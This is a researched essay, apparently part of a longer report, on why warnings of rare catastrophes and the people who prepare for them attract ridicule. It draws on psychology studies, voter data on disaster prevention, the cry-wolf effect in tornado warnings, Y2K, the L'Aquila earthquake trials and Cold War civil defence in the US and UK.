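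Other evidence suggests that people find dangers easy to imagine. *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs* (Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete, 2014) found more beliefs about hazards than about benefits, both in urban legends from the internet and in supernatural beliefs from many of the world's cultures. Disaster films are popular too. Perhaps people enjoy picturing disasters in stories but leave them out when planning their own lives, which would fit Cerulo's thesis. Culture would then supply plenty of images of catastrophe, but mostly from fiction, so someone who warns of a catastrophe may sound as if they have taken a film too seriously.

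### Resemblance to failed prophecy

A scientist who warns of a catastrophe can sound like a preacher announcing the end of the world. Both describe a coming disaster that most people can't see and urge everyone to change their lives before it is too late. Preachers have made such predictions for centuries. The American Baptist preacher William Miller convinced thousands of people that Christ would return by 1844, and newspapers mocked them when the last predicted date, 22 October, passed without incident. Critics of AI warnings often compare them to such prophecies.

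Listeners who put a new warning in this category are using a base rate, which is sensible if the warning belongs there. Miller worked out his date from the Bible, so his failure gives little reason to doubt an astronomer who has calculated an orbit. It gives more reason to doubt someone who, like Miller, keeps setting new dates.

The record of failed prophecies is also less informative than it seems when the prediction is human extinction. Anyone who checks such a record will find only failures, because a correct prediction would have left nobody to check. This problem doesn't apply to smaller catastrophes such as pandemics and wars, because survivors can count how many of the warnings came true.

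Listeners have some reason to connect preparation with religion, since the US survey from early 2021 found that people with apocalyptic beliefs were more likely to prepare. But this finding does not show that the connection causes the ridicule. People who already find a warning absurd may make the comparison with Miller because it is a good insult.

### Suspicion about motives

People and institutions that warn of catastrophe can gain from the alarm. A company sells more survival food, a researcher wins a grant, a campaigner gets on television, and a government acquires emergency powers. Listeners who suspect this motive may treat the warning as a sales pitch, and jokes about bunker sellers often draw on that suspicion.

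Psychologists have found that people can judge someone who profits from doing good more harshly than someone who is simply selfish. They call this the tainted-altruism effect. It suggests that someone who warns of a catastrophe and says "I want to save lives" while selling a book could be judged more harshly than an author who only wants to sell books. But the original examples were about charity, so applying the effect to catastrophe warnings is guesswork.

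Listeners can reasonably give less weight to a source with something to gain, but a motive does not show that a claim is false. A company that sells smoke detectors is right that houses burn down. People who give reassurance may have motives too. A factory owner who says a machine is safe, for example, may want to avoid paying for safer equipment. A fair listener would discount both sources, but people usually ridicule only the one giving the warning.

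### Respect for people who report dangers

Boyer and Parren (2015), in *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, found that mentioning danger can make a writer seem more competent. They showed American participants pairs of nearly identical texts, supposedly by employees describing their company's product, and asked which employee seemed more competent. In each pair, one text contained a warning and the other a neutral remark. For instance, one employee said that pressing control keys while installing a program could damage the hard disk, while the other said that the program would check the disk's condition.

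Of the 111 participants who took long enough to have read the texts, 73% thought the author who gave a warning was more competent than the one who made a neutral remark when the subject was a trek in the Amazon, compared with 69% for the computer program and 56% for a recipe. A second study replaced the neutral remark with a complaint, such as that the manual was hard to follow. Participants still thought the author who gave the warning was more competent, so the advantage did not come just from saying something negative.

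Later research found that the warning helped only when readers could compare the text with one that lacked a warning. When participants read the texts one at a time, they rated the first text about equally useful with or without a warning, at 5.4 and 5.5 out of 7. In another study, participants again thought the author who included a warning was more competent but less pleasant.

In experiments by Timothy Blaine and Pascal Boyer, participants preferred to pass on information about threats over other material, even when the threat was very unlikely (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution, 2017). They also preferred to receive it. Washington University in St. Louis' *New research by Blaine and Boyer in Evolution and Human Behavior* calls the result about unlikely threats particularly surprising, because one might expect people to share the most useful information. Fessler and colleagues found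 that people believe claims about hazards more readily than claims about benefits, especially if they already see the world as dangerous.

### How warners can attract both respect and ridicule

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. People can find someone competent but unpleasant, just as the students found vegetarians moral but preachy. They can also share a frightening story without acting on it. *Doomsday Preppers* attracted viewers partly because disasters are interesting, though many of them presumably laughed at it.

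The sacrifice a precaution requires probably matters too. Avoiding the control keys requires none, so a reader can accept that warning without changing any plans, and even a tiny risk justifies the precaution under the rule for sensible precautions. If following a warning means building a bunker, or making an industry stop what it is doing, listeners have a reason to look for faults in the person who gives it.

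Boyer and Parren also deliberately chose ordinary hazards, because they expected many participants to reject dramatic or outlandish claims out of hand. They guessed that a more serious threat might make the source seem at least as competent, but only if people believed the threat was real. With a tail risk, the dispute is often about whether the threat is real.

They also came from insiders. An employee who admits that a product has a dangerous flaw seems to be speaking against the company's interest, so readers have little reason to suspect an ulterior motive. Unlike a stranger who warns of a catastrophe, an engineer who warns about their own reactor might have the same advantage, although colleagues who helped build it could feel accused, as the participants in the detective task did.

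These differences are plausible explanations, but none of these studies varied them one at a time. To test them directly, researchers would present the same danger as familiar or strange, make the remedy cheap or expensive, and credit the warning to an insider or an outsider. They would also have to ask whether people found the warner ridiculous, which Boyer and Parren did not.

### What holds for rare catastrophes

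The influence of other people's calm has the strongest support. Researchers have found it in responses to smoke, to a fire alarm and in real evacuations, and it is strongest when the danger is unclear, as most tail risks are. But those emergencies lasted minutes or days, and the experiments explain inaction better than they explain ridicule.

The research on reproach deals with hostility directly, but the effect was small for vegetarians, and two attempts to replicate the detective study failed. The research probably applies better to precautions that protect other people than to a private store of food. Cerulo illustrates her thesis with a broad range of examples, but it has little experimental support. Applying the explanations based on failed prophecy and suspected motives to rare catastrophes requires extrapolation. The same is true of the respect that Boyer and Parren found, because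 the most alarming hazard they studied was a leech.

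## Do voters and institutions punish preparation and false alarms?

A politician who admires preparation may still decline to fund it, because the spending may win no votes and an unused precaution looks like waste. Managers and weather forecasters face similar incentives, and all three risk more than ridicule by acting early.

### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with votes in more than 3,000 US counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They counted spending in the three years before each election on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control and firefighter training. They compared each county with itself in other years and adjusted for nationwide swings, so a county that always floods or always votes Republican could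 not produce the result.

Raising disaster relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, and across the country each extra vote cost roughly $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative but too close to zero to count as a punishment, so voters seem to have ignored it. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

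That imbalance is expensive if preparedness works, and Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on it saves about $15. Using county data, they found that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million. The 1% increase cost $6.7 million, so each extra dollar saved $7.37 in a single cycle. Flood defences last longer than that, so Healy and Malhotra added the savings from later cycles, reduced by 4% a year for interest and 6% a year for wear, and reached about $15.

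The $15 estimate has a wide margin of error, which people often omit when they quote it. The uncertainty in the 0.105% alone gives a range of about $3 to $27. The $15 is also an average over past projects, and Healy and Malhotra warn that the next project would probably save less because governments tend to do the most urgent work first. Still, even $3 would be a good return, and the estimate doesn't count lives saved.

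Voters may have been rewarding payments to individuals rather than showing a general preference for relief over prevention. When Healy and Malhotra separated relief spending into payments to individuals and spending on shared needs such as clearing debris, only the payments won votes. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data can't show whether a grant to strengthen someone's own roof would have been as popular as compensation for losing it.

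Voters may also not have known about the preparedness spending. In the late 1990s FEMA ran a programme called Project Impact, which gave 57 communities up to $1 million each and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9% better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only a hint, because the counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme was credited with limiting the damage from that earthquake.

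### Whether voters dislike prevention

Voters might have a good reason to withhold credit for prevention. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, model voters who are rational but can't see politicians' motives. A politician who proposes an expensive sea wall may care about floods or may want to hand contracts to friends. In the model, voters know that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for voters, but they re-elect them anyway and would punish anyone who spent more. Such punishment would be hard to observe, because politicians who expect it avoid the spending.

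A laboratory game supports the idea that suspicion matters. In Andrews, Delton and Kline (2023), *Who Do You Trust?*, players could pay to prevent a simulated disaster, but only the leader knew how much prevention cost, and the leader could exaggerate. When leaders profited from overpayment, players trusted them less and contributed less, according to UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*

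Yet most Americans say they want more prevention, including those who distrust the government. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 adults in 2021. Asked which the government should put first, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. About as many people mentioned prevention unprompted (30%) as relief (33%), so the idea didn't come only from the survey. A second survey in 2023 found much the same priorities, so the pandemic doesn't explain the result either.

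Gilens and colleagues also asked people to judge a hypothetical governor seeking re-election. In some versions, the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster prevention or relief; in others, the governor had refused to. Spending on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending on relief. Because it is easy to support hypothetical taxes, they also looked at real votes. They found 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures had put on general-election ballots since 1990. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects. The gap means little with so few cases, but voters clearly don't always reject preparedness.

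Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, and the median person gave preparedness 48%. Bechtel and Mannino took this as weak support because it was less than half, while Gilens and colleagues took it as strong support because the government gives preparedness a far smaller share. Gilens and colleagues are right on the practical question of whether voters would tolerate more preparedness spending than they now get.

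Bechtel and Mannino also found that people who had lived through a disaster wanted no more preparedness than anyone else. Telling people that earlier investment could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion modestly raised the average share for preparedness, from $44 million to about $49 million. Concern can also fade quickly. In late 2006, a year after Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern, though the two polls asked slightly different questions.

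Voters may like prevention but rarely hear about it, which would reconcile the surveys with the election results. A survey tells people exactly what the governor spent, while a real flood-control project may get only a paragraph in the local paper. Politicians may also misjudge voters. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, a national survey experiment by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. Legislators nonetheless tend to think that voters care more about relief, and are more willing to spend on it, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. Some politicians may therefore be avoiding spending on prevention for fear of a punishment that would never come. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026),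 Short told officials that voters wouldn't punish them for such spending, provided that the project isn't wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with an explanation of the losses it would prevent.

### Credit inside organisations

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, found that managers often don't reward prevention. Managers know far more about their own factories than voters know about levees, so they ought to find prevention easier to reward. The paper's title is a remark by an engineer at a car company, one of more than a dozen organisations that Repenning and Sterman studied over a decade.

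They describe a "capability trap", in which a factory falls behind its target and the manager pushes people to work harder. People find the time by skipping maintenance and training. Output rises at once, because neglected machines take months to wear out. When the machines start breaking down, the factory falls behind again, and the manager pushes even harder.

The manager draws the wrong lesson from the early success. Suppose the factory needs six more hours of production from each worker every week, and workers find two by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping maintenance. The manager sees only the six hours, concludes that the staff had been slacking, and overestimates the benefit of pressure by a factor of three. When the machines break down, the people who rescue production get promoted, and they later promote others like themselves. A project leader admitted to Repenning and Sterman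 that this was how he had got his own job.

Workers also learned to keep quiet about danger. Engineers at one firm had the motto "never reveal you have a problem until you also have the solution". At another, they called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because everyone hid defects and hoped that somebody else's would be discovered first. These engineers feared punishment from their managers more than ridicule, but both fears discouraged warnings.

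Repenning and Sterman rely on interviews and a simulation, which show how the trap works but not how common it is. Their factory managers could also learn from experience more easily than people preparing for a tail risk, because machines break often enough for a patient manager to notice the connection with maintenance. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, an official who cancels the precautions has a 96% chance of finishing a four-year term without one.

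Outcome bias then makes the cancellation look wise. Students in Baron and Hershey's experiments rated the quality of past decisions, and in some cases also said how willing they would be to let the same person decide for them. They were more willing when the decision had turned out well. Choosing a politician or promoting a manager is a similar judgment, so the official who cancelled the precautions and got lucky may well be given more responsibility.

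### Do false alarms destroy trust?

Tornado warnings are frequent and often wrong, so they are a good place to look for the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people ignore later warnings. In 2008, 75% of the US National Weather Service's tornado warnings were false alarms. After a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the meteorologist Mike Smith argued that residents had learned from years of needless sirens to do nothing. Schneier (2012), in *The Problem of False Alarms*, quotes him as blaming both bad forecasts and the way sirens were used. Sirens often sounded across a whole county for a warning that covered a small part of it, so even a correct warning was a false alarm for most people who heard it.

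One disaster isn't enough to test Smith's idea. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter tested it on US tornadoes from 1986 to the mid-2000s. In a 2008 presentation of the work, *The societal impact of the tornado warning process*, they noted that most people in the field believed in the effect but hardly anyone had found evidence of it. Their published paper, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms, after allowing for other differences such as the strength of the storm. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share (roughly the gap between a typical area and a fairly bad one) was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

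That is a serious harm, but it doesn't mean that people stop listening or that forecasters should warn less often. Simmons and Sutter found that the harm from extra false alarms roughly cancelled the benefit of catching more tornadoes, so saving more lives would require better forecasts, not just a change in how cautious forecasters are.

Simmons and Sutter inferred from casualty counts that people had stopped responding. Researchers who asked people directly have often found that false alarms had a smaller effect. JungKyu Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States for a 2019 paper. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took shelter, and it was unrelated to the share that residents thought were false. Most residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Kirstin Dow and Susan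 Cutter studied South Carolina residents after two hurricanes threatened the state in 1996 but hit North Carolina instead. They found that the unnecessary evacuations had little influence on whether residents planned to leave the next time.

In a laboratory study by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people decided each night whether to salt roads against ice, with advice based on a forecast. They followed the advice less when there were many false alarms, but a small reduction in false alarms made no clear difference. Giving them the probability of frost helped more, and a mild night doesn't prove a forecast of a 20% chance of frost wrong.

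The cry-wolf effect probably exists, but it is weaker than in the fable. Roulston and Smith's assumption about how steeply the public's response falls after false alarms looks too pessimistic for tornadoes. Rare catastrophes could be different, because people hear many tornado warnings from the same source, and going down to a cellar for half an hour is almost no trouble. The swine flu programmes of 1976 and 2009 and the 1998 alarm over the asteroid 1997 XF11 were isolated events, and a single embarrassing failure may count for more when there are no successes to compare it with.

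### The year 2000 computer problem

Many programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved memory by storing years as two digits, so "00" could mean 1900 or 2000. By the 1990s, banks, power stations and hospitals used systems with this shortcut, and nobody knew how many would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer consultant, publicised the danger in a 1993 article called "Doomsday 2000". Governments and companies then spent years finding and correcting two-digit dates. The consultancy Gartner estimated the worldwide cost at between $300 billion and $600 billion.

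The Y2K bug caused almost no disruption when the year 2000 began. Lights stayed on and aircraft kept flying, and many people concluded that the threat had been a hoax or a swindle by consultants. Programmers who had worked through the holidays replied that nothing had gone wrong because they had fixed the software. This is Juliette Kayyem's favourite example of the preparedness paradox, and unlike most such cases, it allows a comparison.

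Italy, Russia and South Korea started late or did much less than the United States and Britain, and they had few serious failures either. If the repairs had prevented a collapse, countries without them should have suffered one. The comparison is imperfect, because some of these countries depended less on computers, and those that started late benefited from tools and corrected software that others had already paid for. The economist John Quiggin pointed to a closer comparison within the rich countries, where many schools and small businesses made no special effort and had little trouble. Their systems were simpler than a bank's, however, and someone could usually correct a wrong date on an invoice by hand.

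The bug could do harm where nobody had fixed it. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for the first months of 2000 and gave 154 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Two had abortions as a result, and four women had babies with the condition after the hospital had told them their risk was low.

Most likely, the repairs prevented many expensive faults, some of them dangerous, but the predictions of general collapse were wrong and much of the money was wasted. A bank's central records were worth checking even if the risk of failure was small, but it often wasn't worth checking every office computer in advance, because waiting for one to fail would have cost very little.

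Organisations overspent here, although the capability trap would lead us to expect them to underspend. The predicted disaster had a known date, and any manager who ignored it would have faced lawsuits and dismissal, while nobody was likely to lose their job for checking too much. Healy and Malhotra suspect that something similar happened with airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. When everyone is watching for one failure, officials may prepare too much for it and still neglect dangers that nobody is watching for.

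### L'Aquila, 2009

Over the first months of 2009, a series of small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, believed he could predict earthquakes by measuring radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground. In late March he warned that a strong earthquake was about to hit Sulmona, a town to the south-east. None came, and officials reported him to the police for causing alarm.

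On 31 March several of Italy's leading earthquake experts met in L'Aquila to advise the Civil Protection Department, the national emergency agency. In a phone call the day before, which police were recording for another investigation, the agency's head, Guido Bertolaso, had described the meeting as a "media operation" to calm people down. His deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television interviewer that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy, and agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. Seismologists reject that reasoning. Small tremors release far too little energy to prevent a large earthquake, and they make one slightly more likely.

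The large earthquake came at 3.32 in the morning on 6 April and killed 309 people. Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six of the experts with manslaughter. Many families in L'Aquila traditionally went outside after a strong tremor. The prosecutors argued that some had stayed in bed that night, despite two tremors in the preceding hours, because the authorities had reassured them. In October 2012 a court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

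The prosecutors accused the scientists of assessing the earthquake risk carelessly and giving false comfort, though newspapers around the world described the case as a trial for failing to predict an earthquake. The only conviction that survived was of the official who had reassured the public on television.

Giuliani is also a poor example of a prophet whom the authorities silenced. He had named the wrong town and the wrong week, and nobody has shown that radon can predict earthquakes. Anyone who had fled from Sulmona to L'Aquila would have been moving towards the danger. The authorities had good reason to contradict him, but they made the mistake of giving the public a reassurance that was also unfounded. Bertolaso's phone call is unusually direct evidence that officials' wish to calm people influenced what they told the public.

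The chance of a major earthquake in any given week was still very small, so evacuating a city of about 70,000 people would have been hard to justify. But going outside after a strong tremor meant only one cold night, which was worth it even at a very low probability. Officials could have said that a large earthquake was unlikely but more likely than usual, and let residents keep their old habit of going outside.

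The prosecutions may have made Italian officials more willing to issue warnings. In January 2013, three months after the first verdict, scientists told the authorities that more tremors were possible in Garfagnana, a district of Tuscany. Local mayors passed on the warning and thousands of people spent the night outdoors, but no large earthquake followed.

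## What did ridicule do to civil defence?

Civil defence is the work governments do to protect civilians in war, through shelters, drills, evacuation plans and household advice. During the Cold War it became a standing joke in the United States and Britain, and neither country ended up with much of it. Over the same decades Switzerland and Finland built shelters for most of their people. Congress was refusing to pay for American civil defence before most of the famous jokes appeared, which is a reason to doubt that ridicule caused the difference.

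### A small budget from the start

President Truman set up the Federal Civil Defense Administration in December 1950, a little over a year after the first Soviet atomic test. The agency requested a total of $1.54 billion in its first three budgets, and Congress granted about 10% of that. The figures below come from *Our Missing Shield*, Yoshpe's (1981) history for FEMA.

| Fiscal year | Requested ($ million) | Granted ($ million) |
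|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 403.0 | 31.8 |
| 1952 | 535.0 | 75.3 |
| 1953 | 600.0 | 43.0 |
| 1958 | 130.0 | 39.3 |
| 1962 | 207.6 | 207.6 |
| 1963 | 695.0 | 113.0 |
| 1980 | 108.6 | 100.0 |

After inflation, the 1980 civil defence budget was worth less than the 1951 budget. Yoshpe discusses nine obstacles to the programme, including secrecy, weak federal powers and constant reorganisation, and gives most weight to the indifference of presidents and Congress. He doesn't include ridicule among the nine, although he sympathised with civil defence officials and would have had good reason to blame the people who mocked them.

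The polls he reviewed found that most Americans favoured an adequate programme and thought the country already had more protection than it did. Few opposed it, but they were among the most influential and vocal people in the country. In Link and Phelan's account of stigma, a small group's scorn can matter more than a large group's if the small group has power and the large one doesn't. Yet the agency's first head, Millard Caldwell, thought it pointless to complain about an apathetic public "so long as official apathy is obvious".

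Secrecy also made officials look foolish. By mid-1954 they knew that fallout, the radioactive dust from a nuclear explosion, could kill people far downwind of a hydrogen bomb. They began to change their plans but could not tell the public why until February 1955.

The most mocked product of these years is *Duck and Cover*, a film from the early 1950s in which a cartoon turtle called Bert teaches children to drop and cover their heads when they see a nuclear flash. America (2023), a Jesuit magazine, was still publishing jokes about sheltering under school desks seventy years later. A desk is useless close to the explosion, but further out, where buildings stay up, the blast arrives several seconds after the flash and breaks the windows, so ducking could prevent serious injuries. Much of the film's comic reputation dates from *The Atomic Cafe*, a 1982 documentary that replayed it for laughs,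 and that ridicule came too late to influence the civil defence budgets of the 1950s.

### The drills

From 1954 to 1961 the government held Operation Alert, a yearly exercise in which dozens of cities rehearsed for a nuclear attack, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fear of Fallout* describes. New York State made refusing to take shelter an offence. In 1955 police arrested a group of pacifists who refused, including the Catholic activist Dorothy Day. A judge suspended the sentences of Day and six others who had pleaded guilty. According to CONELRAD, a blog on Cold War history, the Supreme Court turned down the appeals in 1961, with only one justice voting to hear them.

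Meisler, in *Charade of Civil Defense*, thought the 1960 civil defence drill probably had more protest and comedy than the six before it. Twenty students in Schenectady refused to take shelter, and others marched in Hartford with signs saying that civil defence bred militarism. The government gave up the drills in 1962 at the request of the New York City police.

Opponents clearly ended a civil defence activity here, although it was their defiance, rather than ridicule, that made trouble for the police. The protesters also had a serious argument, that rehearsing for nuclear war made people accept it. The drills had no devoted following to lose, either. *Fallout Shelters*, a set of course notes with long extracts from the historian Kenneth Rose's *One Nation Underground* (2001), records that the public hardly cared about them when they began.

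### At the shelter door

On 25 July 1961, during a confrontation with the Soviet Union over Berlin, President Kennedy asked Congress for $207 million for civil defence and got all of it. He also wanted $10 million for a home alarm that would plug into a wall socket, and his administration made shelter builders eligible for insured home-improvement loans, according to American Heritage's *The fallout-shelter craze of 1961*. Companies rushed to sell family shelters.

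Within weeks Americans were arguing about whether a shelter owner could shoot his neighbours. Time's *Gun Thy Neighbor?* quoted a Chicago suburbanite who planned to mount a machine gun at the hatch, and a hardware dealer in Austin who had put four rifles and a pistol in his shelter. The Jesuit priest L. C. McHugh (1961) defended such men in an essay that September. He argued that a shelter holds a fixed amount of food and space, so one person too many lowers everyone's chance of survival, and that a father has no duty to sacrifice his children to strangers. McHugh held that the father could treat people who tried to break in as "unjust aggressors". He said a reader who wanted to be more generous should build a shelter for a next-door neighbour.

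Other clergy were appalled. Angus Dun, the Episcopal bishop of Washington, replied that no Christian conscience could put "saving your own skin" above a neighbour's plight, as Time's *The Sheltered Life* reported. Futility Closet's *Shelter Morality* (2019), drawing on Rose's book, quotes the editors of *Christian Century* asking who would want to live in the society such survivors would build. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, joked that the government could station Father McHugh with a machine gun at every shelter.

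The row may have changed policy. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who worked in the Kennedy White House, later wrote that McHugh's essay made the president reconsider backyard shelters and turn to space in public buildings, according to the editors who reprinted it. Moral disgust at private shelters thus helped the case for public ones, which would have protected more people. But public shelters needed government money, and $495 million of the $695 million the administration requested for 1963 depended on a new law to subsidise shelter construction. Congress never passed the law, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, gave up after two further defeats.

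Private owners did not fill the gap. The Saturday Evening Post's *Why Fallout Shelters Never Caught On* puts sales at about 200,000 shelters in a country of 180 million people, or one for every 900. Time had written of "a million or more" in 1961, but its figure may include stocked cellars that no company sold. Any count would miss hidden shelters. Even a million shelters would have been one for every 180 people.

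Leo Hoegh, who ran civil defence under President Eisenhower, testified in 1960 that many owners kept their shelters secret from the neighbours. McHugh noticed the same secrecy, explained it as a precaution against panicky people at the door, and recommended concealing the entrance. Like the British mothers who hid tins before Brexit, these owners had a practical reason for secrecy, unrelated to embarrassment.

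Rose does think shame played a part. Opponents compared shelter owners to moles and cavemen, and he argues that supporters could never make hiding underground to survive look admirable, however reasonable it was. But when he explains why so few Americans prepared, he begins with money. He also cites doubts that a shelter would survive blast and heat, the easing of tension after the crises over Berlin and Cuba, and unease about the morality of shelters. Ridicule could have added to that unease, but families who couldn't afford a shelter would have gone without one anyway.

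### What a shelter could do

Planners in the early 1950s were thinking of the Blitz, when British civilians sheltered from conventional bombs and mostly survived. That comparison did not hold for anyone near the target of a hydrogen bomb. The distance at which blast wrecks a building grows roughly with the cube root of a bomb's energy, so a bomb 1,000 times as powerful does the same damage ten times as far away, across 100 times the area. The American test of March 1954 released 15 megatons, about 940 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Fires could also merge into a firestorm, as they did in Hamburg in 1943, and kill people in shelters that had survived the blast.

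The defenders' case rested on fallout, which is a different problem. Engineers rate a shelter by its protection factor, the radiation dose outside divided by the dose inside. A dose of 4,000 roentgens in the open would certainly kill, but a shelter with a protection factor of 40 would reduce it to 100, which nearly everyone survives. Fallout's radiation also drops about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so after two days it is roughly a hundredth of its level at one hour, and after two weeks roughly a thousandth.

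Officials made this protection look harder to achieve than it was. In 1955 they set the standard at a protection factor of 5,000, which required concrete walls 26 inches thick. By 1962 they had lowered it to 40. Rose notes that people still pictured thick, expensive walls long after the standard changed.

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn defended Kennedy's programme as cheap insurance against an attack aimed at missile bases and airfields, which would leave most cities standing but cover much of the country in fallout. Rose replies that the two world wars give little hope of such restraint, and that nuclear strikes on military targets would kill huge numbers of civilians anyway. Hanson Baldwin objected in the *Saturday Evening Post* in 1962 that a survivor who left the shelter would need to find uncontaminated ground, and might receive a fatal dose while walking there.

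In 1979 Bardyl Tirana, who had run the federal civil defence agency, estimated that a large nuclear war would kill about 140 million Americans and that thirty years of civil defence might save six to eight million more. Civil defence cost roughly $2.5 billion over those years, according to Yoshpe's table. If there was only a 1% chance that the country would ever need the measures, they saved an expected 70,000 lives at about $36,000 each, which would be a bargain. Tirana thought most of the gain would come from public information about fallout, which was the kind of advice people laughed at most.

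The calculation assumes that civil defence doesn't affect the chance of war. The most serious critics feared that it made war more likely, because leaders who thought their people could survive would take more risks, and an enemy might mistake an evacuation for preparation to strike first. Saving seven million people would reduce a death toll of 140 million by 5%. If the programme also made war about 5% more likely, say by raising the chance from 1% to 1.05%, the extra risk would cancel the benefit. Nobody could measure an effect that small. But the fear had some basis. When Gallup asked in 1961 whether people would choose all-out nuclear war or communist rule, 81% of Americans chose war, compared with 21% of Britons.

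Supporters of civil defence countered that American shelters would make war less likely, because Soviet leaders might press harder in a crisis if they thought their own people were better protected than Americans. The Heritage Foundation's *Is Ronald Reagan Abandoning Civil Defense?* (1985) made this case for more spending.

Some scholars doubt that the plans were ever meant to work. Garrison, in *Bracing for Armageddon* (2006), argues that federal civil defence existed to make the arms race acceptable by falsely assuring people that they could survive. Guy Oakes, in *The Imaginary War* (1994), argues that officials used it to manage the public's fear. The sociologist Lee Clarke, in *Mission Improbable* (1999), calls such plans "fantasy documents", because organisations write them to show they are in control of something nobody knows how to control. Ridiculing a fantasy document is fair criticism.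 But the label fits some parts of civil defence better than others, since a plan to evacuate New York was far more fanciful than a leaflet about staying indoors.

### Enough shovels

The Reagan administration revived civil defence in 1982 with a seven-year, $4.2 billion plan intended to double the number of survivors of a nuclear attack. The plan relied mainly on crisis relocation, moving people out of likely targets when war looked close. The Center for Defense Information, a research group critical of the plan, said this would mean moving 150 million people out of 400 areas.

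The details of civil defence plans were easy to mock. According to Time's *Dig a Hole*, drivers in Washington with odd-numbered licence plates were supposed to let those with even numbers leave first, and the Postal Service would issue emergency change-of-address cards. T. K. Jones, a Pentagon official, told a reporter that Americans could dig a hole, lay doors across it and heap three feet of earth on top, and that everyone would survive "if there are enough shovels to go around". Three feet of packed earth does cut fallout radiation about a thousandfold, so the advice about the hole was sound, but people mostly remembered the absurd promise that everyone would survive.

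Some evidence from these years links mockery directly to official behaviour. Scientists had suggested that older survivors should do the work that exposed people to radiation, since they had fewer years of life to lose. The columnist Mary McGrory responded by imagining old people in walkers setting off through the ashes with shopping lists. James Holton of FEMA admitted to the journalist Zuckerman that such reactions had affected how the agency operated. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that California state officials had deleted the section on nuclear attack from a planning report before passing it to local governments, and that anti-nuclear feeling had helped persuade Congress to limit or scrap several programmes.

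Funding, however, did not fall when the ridicule was at its worst. The Heritage Foundation estimated that Congress raised civil defence spending by about 6% a year after inflation from 1982, though Reagan wanted far more. In 1984 the House voted 301 to 87 against a proposal to end spending on defence against nuclear attack. The White House proposed a cut in early 1985, when it was trying to reduce a large deficit. Its budget office offered $119 million, about a third less than the year before, which effectively ended crisis relocation.

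### Protect and Survive

Britain had dismantled most of its civil defence by then. In 1968 Harold Wilson's government, short of money after devaluing the pound, disbanded the volunteer Civil Defence Corps. When relations with the Soviet Union worsened at the end of the 1970s, the government had a booklet ready, *Protect and Survive*. It told families to whitewash their windows, build a refuge from doors and bags of earth, and store food and water for 14 days.

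The historian E. P. Thompson dismissed the official advice in his 1980 pamphlet *Protest and Survive*, arguing that the way to survive was to get rid of nuclear weapons through mass protest. Raymond Briggs's comic book *When the Wind Blows* (1982) follows a retired couple, Jim and Hilda Bloggs, who trust the government's leaflets and carefully build their refuge. They survive the blast, then die slowly of radiation sickness. Briggs makes their trust in the government pathetic as well as funny. The story is unfair to the advice in one respect, because following it would have saved some people further from the blast.

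Opponents of civil defence could do more than satirise it. Local councils ran much of British civil defence, and many Labour councils wanted nothing to do with nuclear war. With support from the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), they boycotted Hard Rock, a national exercise planned for autumn 1982. The home secretary, William Whitelaw, postponed it indefinitely in July (newspaper reports from that month, listed in Statewatch, 1991). Campbell (1982) then pointed out in *Bad Day at Hard Rock* that the planners had assumed almost no large city or major military target would be hit. Researchers at two universities calculated that even this imagined attack would kill or badly injure 12 million people.

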